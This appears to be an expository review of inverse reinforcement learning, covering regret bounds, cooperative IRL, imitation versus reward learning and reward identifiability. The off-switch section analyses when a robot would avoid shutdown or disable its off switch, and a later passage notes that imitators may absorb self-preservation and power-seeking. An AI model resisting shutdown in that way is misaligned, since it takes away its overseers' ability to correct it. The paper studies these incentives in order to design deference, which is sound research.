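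Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, builds on this result. For a finite list, the method amounts to a weighted vote. Each candidate rule starts with weight 1/|R|, and the learner gives the answer that the largest total weight of rules accepts. After seeing the demonstration, the learner deletes every rule that rejects the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own. The true rule's weight therefore doubles whenever the learner is wrong, even though the learner never finds out which of its answers were wrong. After M mistakes the true rule has weight 2^M/|R|. The total weight never rises above 1, for a reason given below, so M can't be more than log₂ |R|. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

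### One vote at every scale

With continuous weights there are infinitely many candidates, so they can't each start with a fixed share of the vote. One fix is to use a finite grid of candidates such that every possible objective is within ε of one of them. The distance between two objectives is the largest difference between the shortfalls they assign to the same action, scaled so that the largest possible shortfall is 1. A grid for d weights needs at most about (A/ε)^d points for some constant A.

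A grid point is only approximately right, so its test has to accept any action whose shortfall, computed from that grid point, is at most ε. The counting argument then limits the number of rounds with a true shortfall above 2ε, but it does not limit the number with smaller shortfalls, which could add up to 2εT. Choosing ε near 1/T keeps this total small but makes the grid so fine that the bound is again of order d log T.

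Dewasurendra's solution is to use all tolerances at once, in a single vote:

1. For each scale j = 1, 2, 3, …, build a grid with accuracy ε_j = 2^(−j−1) and divide a total weight of 2^(−j) equally among its points.
2. Turn every grid point into a test that accepts an action if the point puts its shortfall at ε_j or less.
3. When a menu arrives, pick the action that the largest total weight of tests accepts, counting all scales together.
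4. After seeing the expert's pick, delete every test that rejects it.
5. Double every test that accepts the expert's pick and rejects the learner's, and leave the others alone.

The total weight starts at 1 and can't increase. Doubling adds the weight of the tests that accept only the expert's pick. Deletion removes at least the weight of the tests that accept only the learner's pick. The learner's pick won the vote, so the weight removed is at least as large as the weight added.

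At each scale, some grid point lies within ε_j of the true objective. The expert's pick has a true shortfall of zero, so this point's test always accepts it and the learner never deletes the test. If the learner's pick has a true shortfall above 2ε_j = 2^(−j), the same test must reject it, and its weight doubles. Let N_j be the size of the grid and M_j the number of rounds in which the shortfall exceeds 2^(−j). The weight of this one test can't exceed the total, so

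(2^(−j) / N_j) × 2^(M_j) ≤ 1, which gives M_j ≤ log₂ N_j + j

This holds at every scale simultaneously. With ten attributes and a finite menu in each round, at most 36 rounds can have a shortfall of more than half the maximum, and at most 135 can have one of more than a thousandth or so. Each halving of the threshold allows only 11 more rounds, while the damage that each of them can do also halves. Summing over the scales gives

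total shortfall ≤ Σ 2^(−j) M_j ≤ d(log₂ A + 3) + 2

For ten attributes, where A = 3, this is less than 48 times the largest possible shortfall in one round, no matter how many rounds there are.

In a stress test, an adversary kept choosing the question on which the learner's current error was largest. Over 512 rounds, the shared vote's total loss averaged 2.07, compared with 88.92 for a vote with a single tolerance of 1/4 and 21.32 for one with a single tolerance of 1/32.

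The method also works with an imperfect expert if the learner lowers the weight of tests that reject the expert's pick instead of deleting them. The total shortfall is then at most of order Δ + d, where Δ is the expert's own total shortfall from the best available actions. Dewasurendra shows that the factor in front of Δ can be made arbitrarily close to 1, though this makes the fixed term larger. The learner can therefore do almost as well as a flawed expert, with an added shortfall that does not grow with the number of rounds.

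No learner can improve on order d in general. Dewasurendra's proof uses d unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with its own weight of +1 or −1 that determines the correct answer. Earlier answers give no information about later ones, so any learner gets half the questions wrong on average and loses d/2.

### The price of voting

The vote is an improper learner. It doesn't base its choices on a single estimate of the objective, and it may choose an action that no weights would rank first. Suppose the menu is (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49), and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. One of the first two actions is always worth at least 0.5, so the third, a compromise, is never the best. But if the plausible weights are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the compromise loses only 0.21 under either, while each of the other actions loses 0.4 under one of them. Tests with a tolerance of 1/4 accept the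 compromise under both candidates, so it wins if those candidates have most of the voting weight.

This is sensible hedging, much like the mixed policies of apprenticeship learning. However, the learner has no coherent estimate of what the expert wants.

The vote can also take a lot of computation. The number of tests can grow like T to a power proportional to d, so ten attributes and a thousand rounds could require something like 10³⁰ tests. The calculation is manageable when the objective has a single unknown parameter. Dewasurendra tried this case on film ratings from ten users, fitting a model of each user's taste and hiding only one angle in it from the learner. In each of 256 rounds, the learner chose from ten films and then saw which one the user had rated highest. Measured by the fitted model, the learner's total shortfall averaged 3.53, compared with 7.74 for a learner that kept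 an explicit estimate and 14.82 for the users' own ratings. The learner outperformed all ten users, but only because this measure takes the fitted model as the truth and counts a user's departures from it as mistakes.

### A finite total with an explicit estimate

Within weeks, Cai and colleagues showed that a finite bound of order d needs neither an improper learner nor a huge calculation. Their learner fixes an estimate p before it sees the menu and then picks the best action under p. Let v be the direction from the learner's pick to the expert's, scaled to length 1. The learner also keeps a matrix H, which records how much it has learned in each direction. After a disagreement it calculates s = √(v·H⁻¹v) and updates

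H ← H + (τ/s) vvᵀ

p ← p + α H⁻¹v

where τ and α are small constants. The estimate moves a long way in unexplored directions and only a little in familiar ones. Each step reduces the squared distance from p to the true weights, as measured by H, by an amount proportional to the round's loss, at a cost of at most α²s². The total loss is therefore finite if the sum of s² is.

Dividing by s makes that sum finite. With a single attribute, s² shrinks like 1/t², which has a finite sum. Without the division, s² would shrink like 1/t, and the sum would grow like log T.

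This proof works as long as the expert's pick in each round is at least as good as the learner's by the expert's own standard, even if the expert isn't optimal. The regret then measures how far the learner's picks fall short of the expert's actual picks.

Cai and colleagues also explain why the lower bound of d/2 does not show that order d is optimal under their own assumptions. That bound allows each weight to be as large as 1, but their analysis assumes that the whole weight vector has length at most 1. Under that assumption, d equal weights can each be only 1/√d, and the same argument gives a lower bound of order √d. Hidden rewards do not cause this minimum, which remains even if the learner is told its exact loss after every round, because it has to guess before it finds out.

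Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, achieved a bound of order √d with a randomised, improper learner. That settled the growth rate, but the proven constant is about two million. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, then obtained a bound of less than 13√d with a deterministic learner that keeps an explicit estimate. They changed one feature of Cai and colleagues' method, in which increases in H were permanent and so had to be small. The new learner cancels an increase once the estimate has moved far enough in that direction, so it can make much larger ones. For 100 attributes, the guaranteed total falls from about 2,080 to about 128. AI systems found both proofs, and the later one has been fully checked in the proof language Lean.

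The table compares the bounds for arbitrary menus, leaving out constants and assuming that weights and actions have length at most 1. The last column leaves out the work of finding the best action for given weights.

| Result | Total regret | Explicit estimate | Extra work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | √T | Yes | d |
| Besbes and colleagues | d⁴ log T | Yes | Polynomial in d and T |
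| Gollapudi and colleagues | d log T, or exp(O(d log d)) | Yes | Polynomial in d and T |
| Sakaue and colleagues | d log T | Yes | d², plus a projection |
| Dewasurendra | d | No | T to a power of order d |
| Cai and colleagues | d | Yes | d² |
| Sakaue | √d | No | dT to a power of order d, or more |
| Gupta and colleagues | √d | Yes | d² log T on average |

An explicit estimate may still be inaccurate. Gupta and colleagues' learner starts with an estimate of zero, which is at most 1 away from the true weights. Their theorem guarantees only that the final estimate is within about 1.46 of the true weights, so it may be further from them than the initial estimate was, even though the total regret is as small as possible up to a constant.

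The best rate also depends on what the learner knows about the weights in advance. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, extends Gupta and colleagues' method to other sets of weights and to experts who make mistakes. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, as in the worked example above, the total shortfall against the expert's actual choices is at most of order

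log(d + 1) + √(D log(d + 1))

where D is the expert's own total shortfall from the best actions. The learner doesn't need to know D. With ten attributes and an expert who loses 100 in total, this comes to about 18, constants aside.

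## The case for recovering the objective itself

A learner can choose almost perfectly from menus with a poor estimate of the expert's weights, so the poor estimate does no harm if the learner only chooses from menus. Researchers who want the objective itself usually expect the learner to leave the setting in which the expert taught it. Abbeel and Ng called the reward function, rather than the policy or the value function, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and wrote that all of reinforcement learning presupposes this. They offered the claim as a premise, without trying to prove it.

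Three main arguments support recovering the expert's objective. A reward carries over to new situations, it lets a learner surpass its teacher, and a system that accounts for its uncertainty about the reward has a reason to defer to people. The arguments rest on different assumptions, so one can fail while the others hold.

### Carrying a reward into new situations

A policy for Abbeel and Ng's large grid lists an action for each of 16,384 cells, while the reward is only 64 numbers, one per block. If someone builds a wall across the middle of the grid, the policy still sends the agent straight at it, and the value function is out of date because it depends on the old travel times. The reward hasn't changed, so a planner with a map of the wall can use the same 64 numbers to find a way round without new demonstrations.

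Abbeel and Ng also point to biology, where simple reward functions often account for complicated behaviour. One example is the principle that primates move their limbs to minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

All this assumes that the learner has the right reward, or one whose errors don't matter in the new situation. The weights learned from Abbeel and Ng's middle-lane driver made collisions slightly rewarding, which hardly mattered on the original road. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a planner with those weights would slightly favor whichever open lane allowed more collisions. This is why proofs of transfer usually require demonstrations from several environments.

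### Doing better than the teacher

A learner that copies a mediocre driver perfectly will drive only as well as that driver. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which compares ways of getting useful work safely from AI systems, finds no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the ability of the people imitated. A learner that knows what the driver wanted could use faster reactions and longer planning to achieve it more fully.

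This argument doesn't fit well with most IRL, which assumes the expert is close to optimal. If the inferred reward makes the expert exactly optimal, no learner with the same abilities in the same world can do better under that reward. To surpass the expert, a learner needs abilities the expert lacks or an account of where the expert goes wrong. Syed and Schapire's apprentice relied on the designers' prior knowledge of which features were good.

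*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies one such account, in which the person is still learning. Its example is someone who tries a range of film genres before settling on thrillers. A recommendation system that treated every choice as optimal would mistake the early experiments for lasting tastes.

### Value learning

Value learning means building a system that learns what people want and acts on what it has learned. Its advocates contrast it with an approach in which a person specifies a goal, such as winning at chess or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Stuart Russell, who posed the IRL problem in 1998, calls that approach the standard model of AI.

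Russell discussed the standard model in an October 2026 interview, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian report of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that it worked well in laboratories, where people could foresee most of what might be done by a robot that could only drive to the lift or fetch a visitor. In the open world, a powerful machine may carry out a badly specified goal to the letter, as in the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then lost his food and family to the wish.

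Russell now regrets using the word "alignment" for this problem in 2014. People take it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable.

Value learning depends on all three arguments. If what a system learned about people's wishes didn't carry over to new situations, people would have to demonstrate everything again. If the system could never surpass its teachers, copying them would usually be simpler. And the system's estimate of people's wishes will be wrong somewhere, so people need to be able to correct it.

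### A game in which the human teaches

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to running IRL on a person and giving the resulting reward to a robot. A person's morning behaviour shows that they want coffee, but the robot shouldn't want coffee for itself. IRL also assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would show where the spare supplies are and explain what to do if a pot is left on the hotplate.

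Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot who share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human learns θ at the start, though both know the prior probability of each value. At every step, both observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The game has no separate bonus for teaching or learning, but the human has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot earns more for both of them.

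Cooperative games with private information are normally extremely hard to solve. Here θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the game equivalent to a planning problem for a single agent with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where |S| and |Θ| are the numbers of world states and possible values of θ. The robot can act optimally using only the current state and its probabilities for θ, without remembering the history. However, they acknowledge that the optimal solution assumes the human and robot can coordinate their policies perfectly in advance, which is infeasible.

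In the main example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects expert behaviour infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It plans for the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. Compared with making one of each, the expert demonstration adds 0.02 to the value of what the human makes and takes 4.1 from the value of what the robot makes.

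The human should make one paperclip and one staple when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554, whereas an expert acting alone does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Two staples from the human lead to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51, so one of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, it is better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92. This example proves Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 3, which states that in some games the best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is to give it something other than an expert demonstration. The average gain here is small, as teaching raises the expected total over all values of θ from 69 to about 69.3.

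Their experiment used a simulated robot on a grid, with a reward that was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features. A simulated human steered for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random position and acted alone on the reward it had inferred. For the inference it used maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people choose better paths with exponentially higher probability. In one condition, the human simply collected as much reward as possible. In the other, the human chose the path τ that maximised

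φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) denotes the path's feature totals, φ_θ denotes the totals the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much teaching matters relative to reward.

Across 500 random rewards, the instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the robot's regret against a robot that knew the true reward, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the difference between the behaviour that each would produce. The F statistic, which compares the effect with the noise, was above 962 on every measure (p < 0.0001). In one illustrated case, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas.

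F statistics this large show that the effect is reliable, but not how large it is. The "human" was also a program designed around the robot's inference method, and few real teachers know so well how their learners make inferences. In a follow-up test, regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately reliable demonstrator. A robot that expects random behaviour can't learn from what it observes, and if it expects perfection, too many rewards predict the same path.

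*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a similar advantage over standard IRL on a cooking task, where the human's early actions could signal which recipe was being made. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier games of this kind had about ten possible rewards or fewer and goals such as collecting lemons, whereas its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters.

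Two papers address the computing and coordination problems. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the human can settle the goal with a single action, by choosing among actions that do the immediate task equally well. Standard inference cannot settle the goal in these games because it treats those actions as equivalent. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with which the human and the assistant can each learn near-optimal policies over repeated rounds.

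### A reason to leave the off switch alone

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that uncertainty about its goal can remove the robot's incentive to avoid being switched off.

In their model the robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and U may be negative. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch. The robot wants the best outcome for the human but doesn't know U. Its incentive to wait is

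Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the human knows the value and always decides correctly, waiting is worth 8, because the human blocks the action when it is worth −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, the advantage of waiting, Δ, is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action's value, U, could have either sign. The human's decision gives the robot free information, which can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

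Now let the human decide correctly only with probability q. Waiting is then worth 12q − 4, so the robot should defer only if q is above two thirds. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, q has to be above 98%. If the robot is completely certain, the human must never make a mistake. More generally, when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ,

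Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |m| P(C)

where π′ is the slope of π and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions respond strongly to U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random.

Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But the same formula creates a problem for value learning, because the better a system learns what people want, the smaller its uncertainty σ becomes and the less reason it has to defer to people who make mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with a boundedly rational human, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain,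 though this does not show that uncertainty is sufficient.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because such a robot would ask too often to be useful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They point out that in their model the human is the robot's only source of information about U. If another source were available, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

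*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. In an assistance game, the robot is uncertain which utility function the human has but assumes that the human has one. If people's wishes don't fit any utility function, the robot can't learn this from any amount of evidence. The objection seems right about the formal model, though it is less damaging to the practical advice to keep machines uncertain. Russell still gives that advice. In November 2026, Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported his proposal that AI systems remain uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, put humanity's interests ahead of an individual user's.

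### The reward as a classifier

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reads Abbeel and Ng's algorithm very differently in the Arbital post on apprenticeship learning and mimicry. He calls the weights that the algorithm finds in each round a classifier, because they separate the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The planner then looks for a policy the classifier would label as the expert's. On this reading the whole procedure is imitation, and it needs a good test for expert-like behaviour rather than the expert's true objective.

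The theory of these games supports this reading. The equilibrium weights in the game of speed and safety carried no information about the expert, and GAIL did well with an actual classifier instead of a reward. But such a classifier is unlikely to transfer well, because it only has to distinguish one learner from one expert in one environment.

Christiano also gives an example in which imitation goes wrong. In a video game, the human sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may then treat star-collecting as a sign that the player is human. A learner trained on that signal chases stars and ends up with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. Christiano proposes that the human inspect the classifier, stop collecting stars, and look for ways to score well that the learner can copy. As in cooperative IRL, the human should adapt the demonstration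 to the learner, but here to make it easy to copy rather than to reveal a preference.

Christiano concedes that Abbeel and Ng's method will never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that the features can measure. But he thinks a learner could still far exceed what people can do alone by copying demonstrators who use powerful AI assistants. He leaves open whether this would capture everything AI can do. He sees a more serious difficulty in the fact that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal in another way.

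### When the reward is slightly wrong

A learner that optimises an inferred reward may do more harm than an imitator if the reward is a little off. Let w be the true weights, ŵ the learned ones and δ the length of the difference between them. The learner picks the best policy π for ŵ, so π scores at least as well as the expert under ŵ. It follows that

w·μ_E − w·μ(π) ≤ (w − ŵ)·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≤ δ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖

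The possible shortfall is the error in the weights times the distance between the learner's feature totals and the expert's. Imitating the expert keeps that distance small, but strong planning doesn't necessarily do so. The distance usually has to be large for the learner to transfer to a new setting or surpass the expert.

If the feature list is complete and δ is tiny, the damage is still limited. Missing features are more dangerous because they may hardly matter where the expert goes but matter enormously elsewhere. Recordings of careful drivers contain no evidence about how bad it is to drive through a town at 200 kilometres per hour.

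One common safeguard is to optimise the reward but penalise the learner's KL divergence from a trusted imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this may fail in unfamiliar situations, where an open-minded Bayesian imitator can't confidently rule out simple behaviour, even behaviour the demonstrator would never choose. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, so the penalty for adopting one may be small. The paper proposes using a more cautious imitator, like the one that Cohen and colleagues designed to ask for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. That imitator assigns zero probability to any action that a leading hypothesis rules out, so the KL penalty for taking that action is infinite.

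*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) defends reward-seeking with a different safeguard. Its agent learns alongside a human mentor and plans for the worst of the worlds it considers plausible. The paper proves a safety guarantee, but it argues only informally that the agent would outperform its mentor, which would be the main advantage over imitation. It suggests, plausibly, that people very often fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real.

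Imitation isn't automatically safe either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a system trained to continue human text can absorb not only skills but also malicious behaviour and the full range of human goals, including self-preservation and the pursuit of power. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, because it keeps an event unlikely only if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

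Some recent proposals require less than a faithful copy or a complete objective. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Christiano's stated aim is similar in scope. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, which introduces a November 2026 interview, describes it as a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it, and writes that Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control one.

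Russell's side doesn't expect exact recovery either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Russell, state that behaviour can't determine the exact reward, and instead use several weaker standards. The weakest requires only that the inferred reward lead to the right action.

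## How much of an objective behaviour can reveal

Real demonstrations are limited in number and never perfectly consistent, and nobody knows exactly how people make choices. To find the most that behaviour could reveal, theorists set these problems aside and assume the learner knows the expert's complete policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the rule the expert uses to turn a reward into choices. If the learner still can't work out some part of the reward, more demonstrations of the same kind won't help.

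The answer depends heavily on the rule. An expert who never makes mistakes reveals less than one who makes them in a known pattern.

### An expert who always picks the best action

Suppose first that the reward depends only on the state. Let R be the list of state rewards, P_a the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π the matrix under the expert's policy. The expert's values satisfy V = R + γP_π V, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward and differ only in where they lead. The expert's policy is therefore optimal exactly when the states it leads to are, on average, at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

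(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

This is Ng and Russell's condition. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call it a fundamental theorem of the field. The learner knows everything to the left of R, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the optimality conditions, because their left-hand side is then zero. An expert with this reward has no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise such an expert without misjudging others, since an indifferent expert may behave exactly like one who has preferences.

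### Two states and two actions

A small example shows how loosely the inequalities constrain the reward. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. The expert earns 1 for acting in B and 0 for acting in A, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the best policy is to move in A and stay in B. If the learner assumes one reward per state, Ng and Russell's condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A).

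If the reward may also depend on the action, there are four unknown numbers and only two inequalities:

r(A, stay) ≤ ½ r(A, move) + ½ r(B, stay)

r(B, move) ≤ 1½ r(B, stay) − ½ r(A, move)

The rewards for the two actions the expert takes can be any numbers, as long as the rewards for the other two are low enough. Lowering the reward for staying in A from 0 to −1,000 would not change the expert's behaviour, so watching an expert who makes no mistakes never shows how bad a mistake would be.

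### Changes that behaviour can't detect

Some of this ambiguity comes only from the choice of scale and zero point for the rewards. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, and doubling every reward doubles every value, so neither change affects which policy is best. Amin and Singh therefore treat an agent with state rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as having the same incentives as one with 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call this ambiguity representational and consider it superficial. They call ambiguity experimental when it is between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

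Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change which behaviour is best when the agent can influence how long a task lasts. In a maze that ends at the exit, for example, a bonus of 1 per step gives the agent a reason never to leave. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, notes that such constants are harmless only if something controls the length of an episode.

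Potential shaping is a more serious ambiguity. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for going from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses that state's potential on the next step. Over a whole path, these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, which the agent can't influence. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are (recounted in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

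In the two-state example, let A have a potential of 2 and B a potential of 0. The table gives the rewards before and after shaping, along with the action values. An action's value is the total discounted reward for taking it once and then acting optimally.

| State and action | Reward | Action value | Shaped reward | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Move in A | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
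| Stay in B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Move in B | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Shaping lowers both action values in A by 2 and leaves those in B unchanged. Moving is still better in A, and staying is still better in B, each by 0.5. But in both states, the expert now takes the action with the lower immediate reward, so someone reading only the shaped rewards might think the expert hated leaving A and enjoyed leaving B.

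Rewards may also depend on chance outcomes. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the expert behaves the same way whether both outcomes give a reward of 1 or one gives 2 and the other 0. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change redistribution. It includes any change to the reward for a transition that cannot happen.

States the expert never reaches are another source of ambiguity. An expert who starts in B never leaves, so the learner never sees what the expert would do in A. The learner can infer only that A is not attractive enough for the expert to leave B.

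### An expert who sometimes picks a worse action

A soft-optimal expert maximises total reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, which is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities in each state visited. The result is a policy that takes every action with some probability and favours better ones exponentially:

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ )

Here V and Q are the state and action values with the bonus included. As λ approaches zero, the expert's choices approach perfect ones.

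Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what such a policy reveals. Taking logarithms and using the fact that Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v is the expert's value function. The learner knows π, λ and the transition probabilities, but not v. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v will do. For each choice, there is exactly one reward under which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is its value function. The policy therefore fixes the reward up to an arbitrary function of the state.

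The main step in the proof is to show that the constructed reward's value function V equals v. At the state where V − v is largest, the difference can be at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive. The same argument at the state where the difference is smallest shows that it can't be negative.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n unknowns. Any two rewards that fit differ by a term of the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)], which is potential shaping averaged over the next state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions, where the learner also can't detect changes to the reward on sets that the expert reaches with probability zero.

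### What the mistakes add

In the two-state example with λ = 1, the soft-optimal expert takes the better action about 62% of the time in each state. Those odds are about 1.65 to 1, and the natural logarithm of the odds is 0.5, so the better action is worth 0.5 more than the other. A perfect expert's choice shows only that the action it takes is worth at least as much as the other.

Now suppose the penalty for staying in A is 10. A perfect expert would behave as before, but the soft-optimal expert would stay in A only about once in 44,000 visits instead of 38% of the time. A learner who knows λ can therefore infer the penalty for a mistake from how often the expert makes it. Without λ, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out, a change in the scale of the rewards can be indistinguishable from a change in the noise. For example, doubling both λ and every reward leaves all the probabilities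 unchanged.

The expert's mistakes also rule out zero reward here, because an expert with zero reward would choose each action half the time. Kim and colleagues argue in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the usual constant-reward example wrongly suggests that no model of choice can identify the reward. They study soft-optimal experts who have a deadline and a reward that doesn't change over time.

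A deadline helps because the expert's policy changes as the deadline approaches. Suppose the two-state task ends after two steps. On the last step the expert has no future rewards to consider and chooses at random, which shows that both actions in a state give the same reward. One step earlier, an expert in A moves 62% of the time. Moving must therefore be worth 0.5 more, so acting in B on the last step must give 1 more reward than acting in A. The learner has recovered the whole reward up to a constant, from one expert in one environment. Without a deadline, the expert's behaviour never reveals immediate rewards separately from future ones.

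Cao and colleagues extend this result to random transitions. For deterministic transitions, they show that if the agent can stay put in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough. The learner must also know the reward for the final state.

All of this depends on knowing the exact pattern of the expert's mistakes. An expert who stayed in A out of habit would seem to mind staying there less than they do.

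### Choosing one reward that fits

The simplest way to deal with ambiguity is a rule that picks one reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used linear programming to choose a reward that separates the expert's policy as clearly as possible from the alternatives. With one reward per state, each between 0 and 1, this rule gives the right answer in the two-state example. It also excludes zero reward, which doesn't separate policies at all. But the rule is a heuristic, and real experts may well be choosing between options that are nearly equally good.

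A later version of this idea, maximum margin planning, looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a margin that grows with how much the alternative differs from it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there may be no such reward if the expert makes mistakes or the model leaves out something the expert can see.

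Their own method starts from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature totals. Many different mixtures of paths can do this. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because it favours no path over another except as far as the totals require. For deterministic transitions, this gives

P(path) ∝ exp(θ·f(path))

where f(path) lists the feature totals of the path and θ is a list of weights. They fit θ by maximum likelihood. The slope of the log-likelihood is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's, so the two match at the maximum. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee therefore still holds.

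An alternative is to apply a similar formula at each junction, using the value of the best route after each turn. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two formulas on three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The junction formula gives the two overlapping routes a probability of 25% each and the other route 50%, while the path formula gives all three equal probability. The junction formula can also give the same routes different probabilities on the journey back.

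They tested the method on about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route matched an average of 78.8% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

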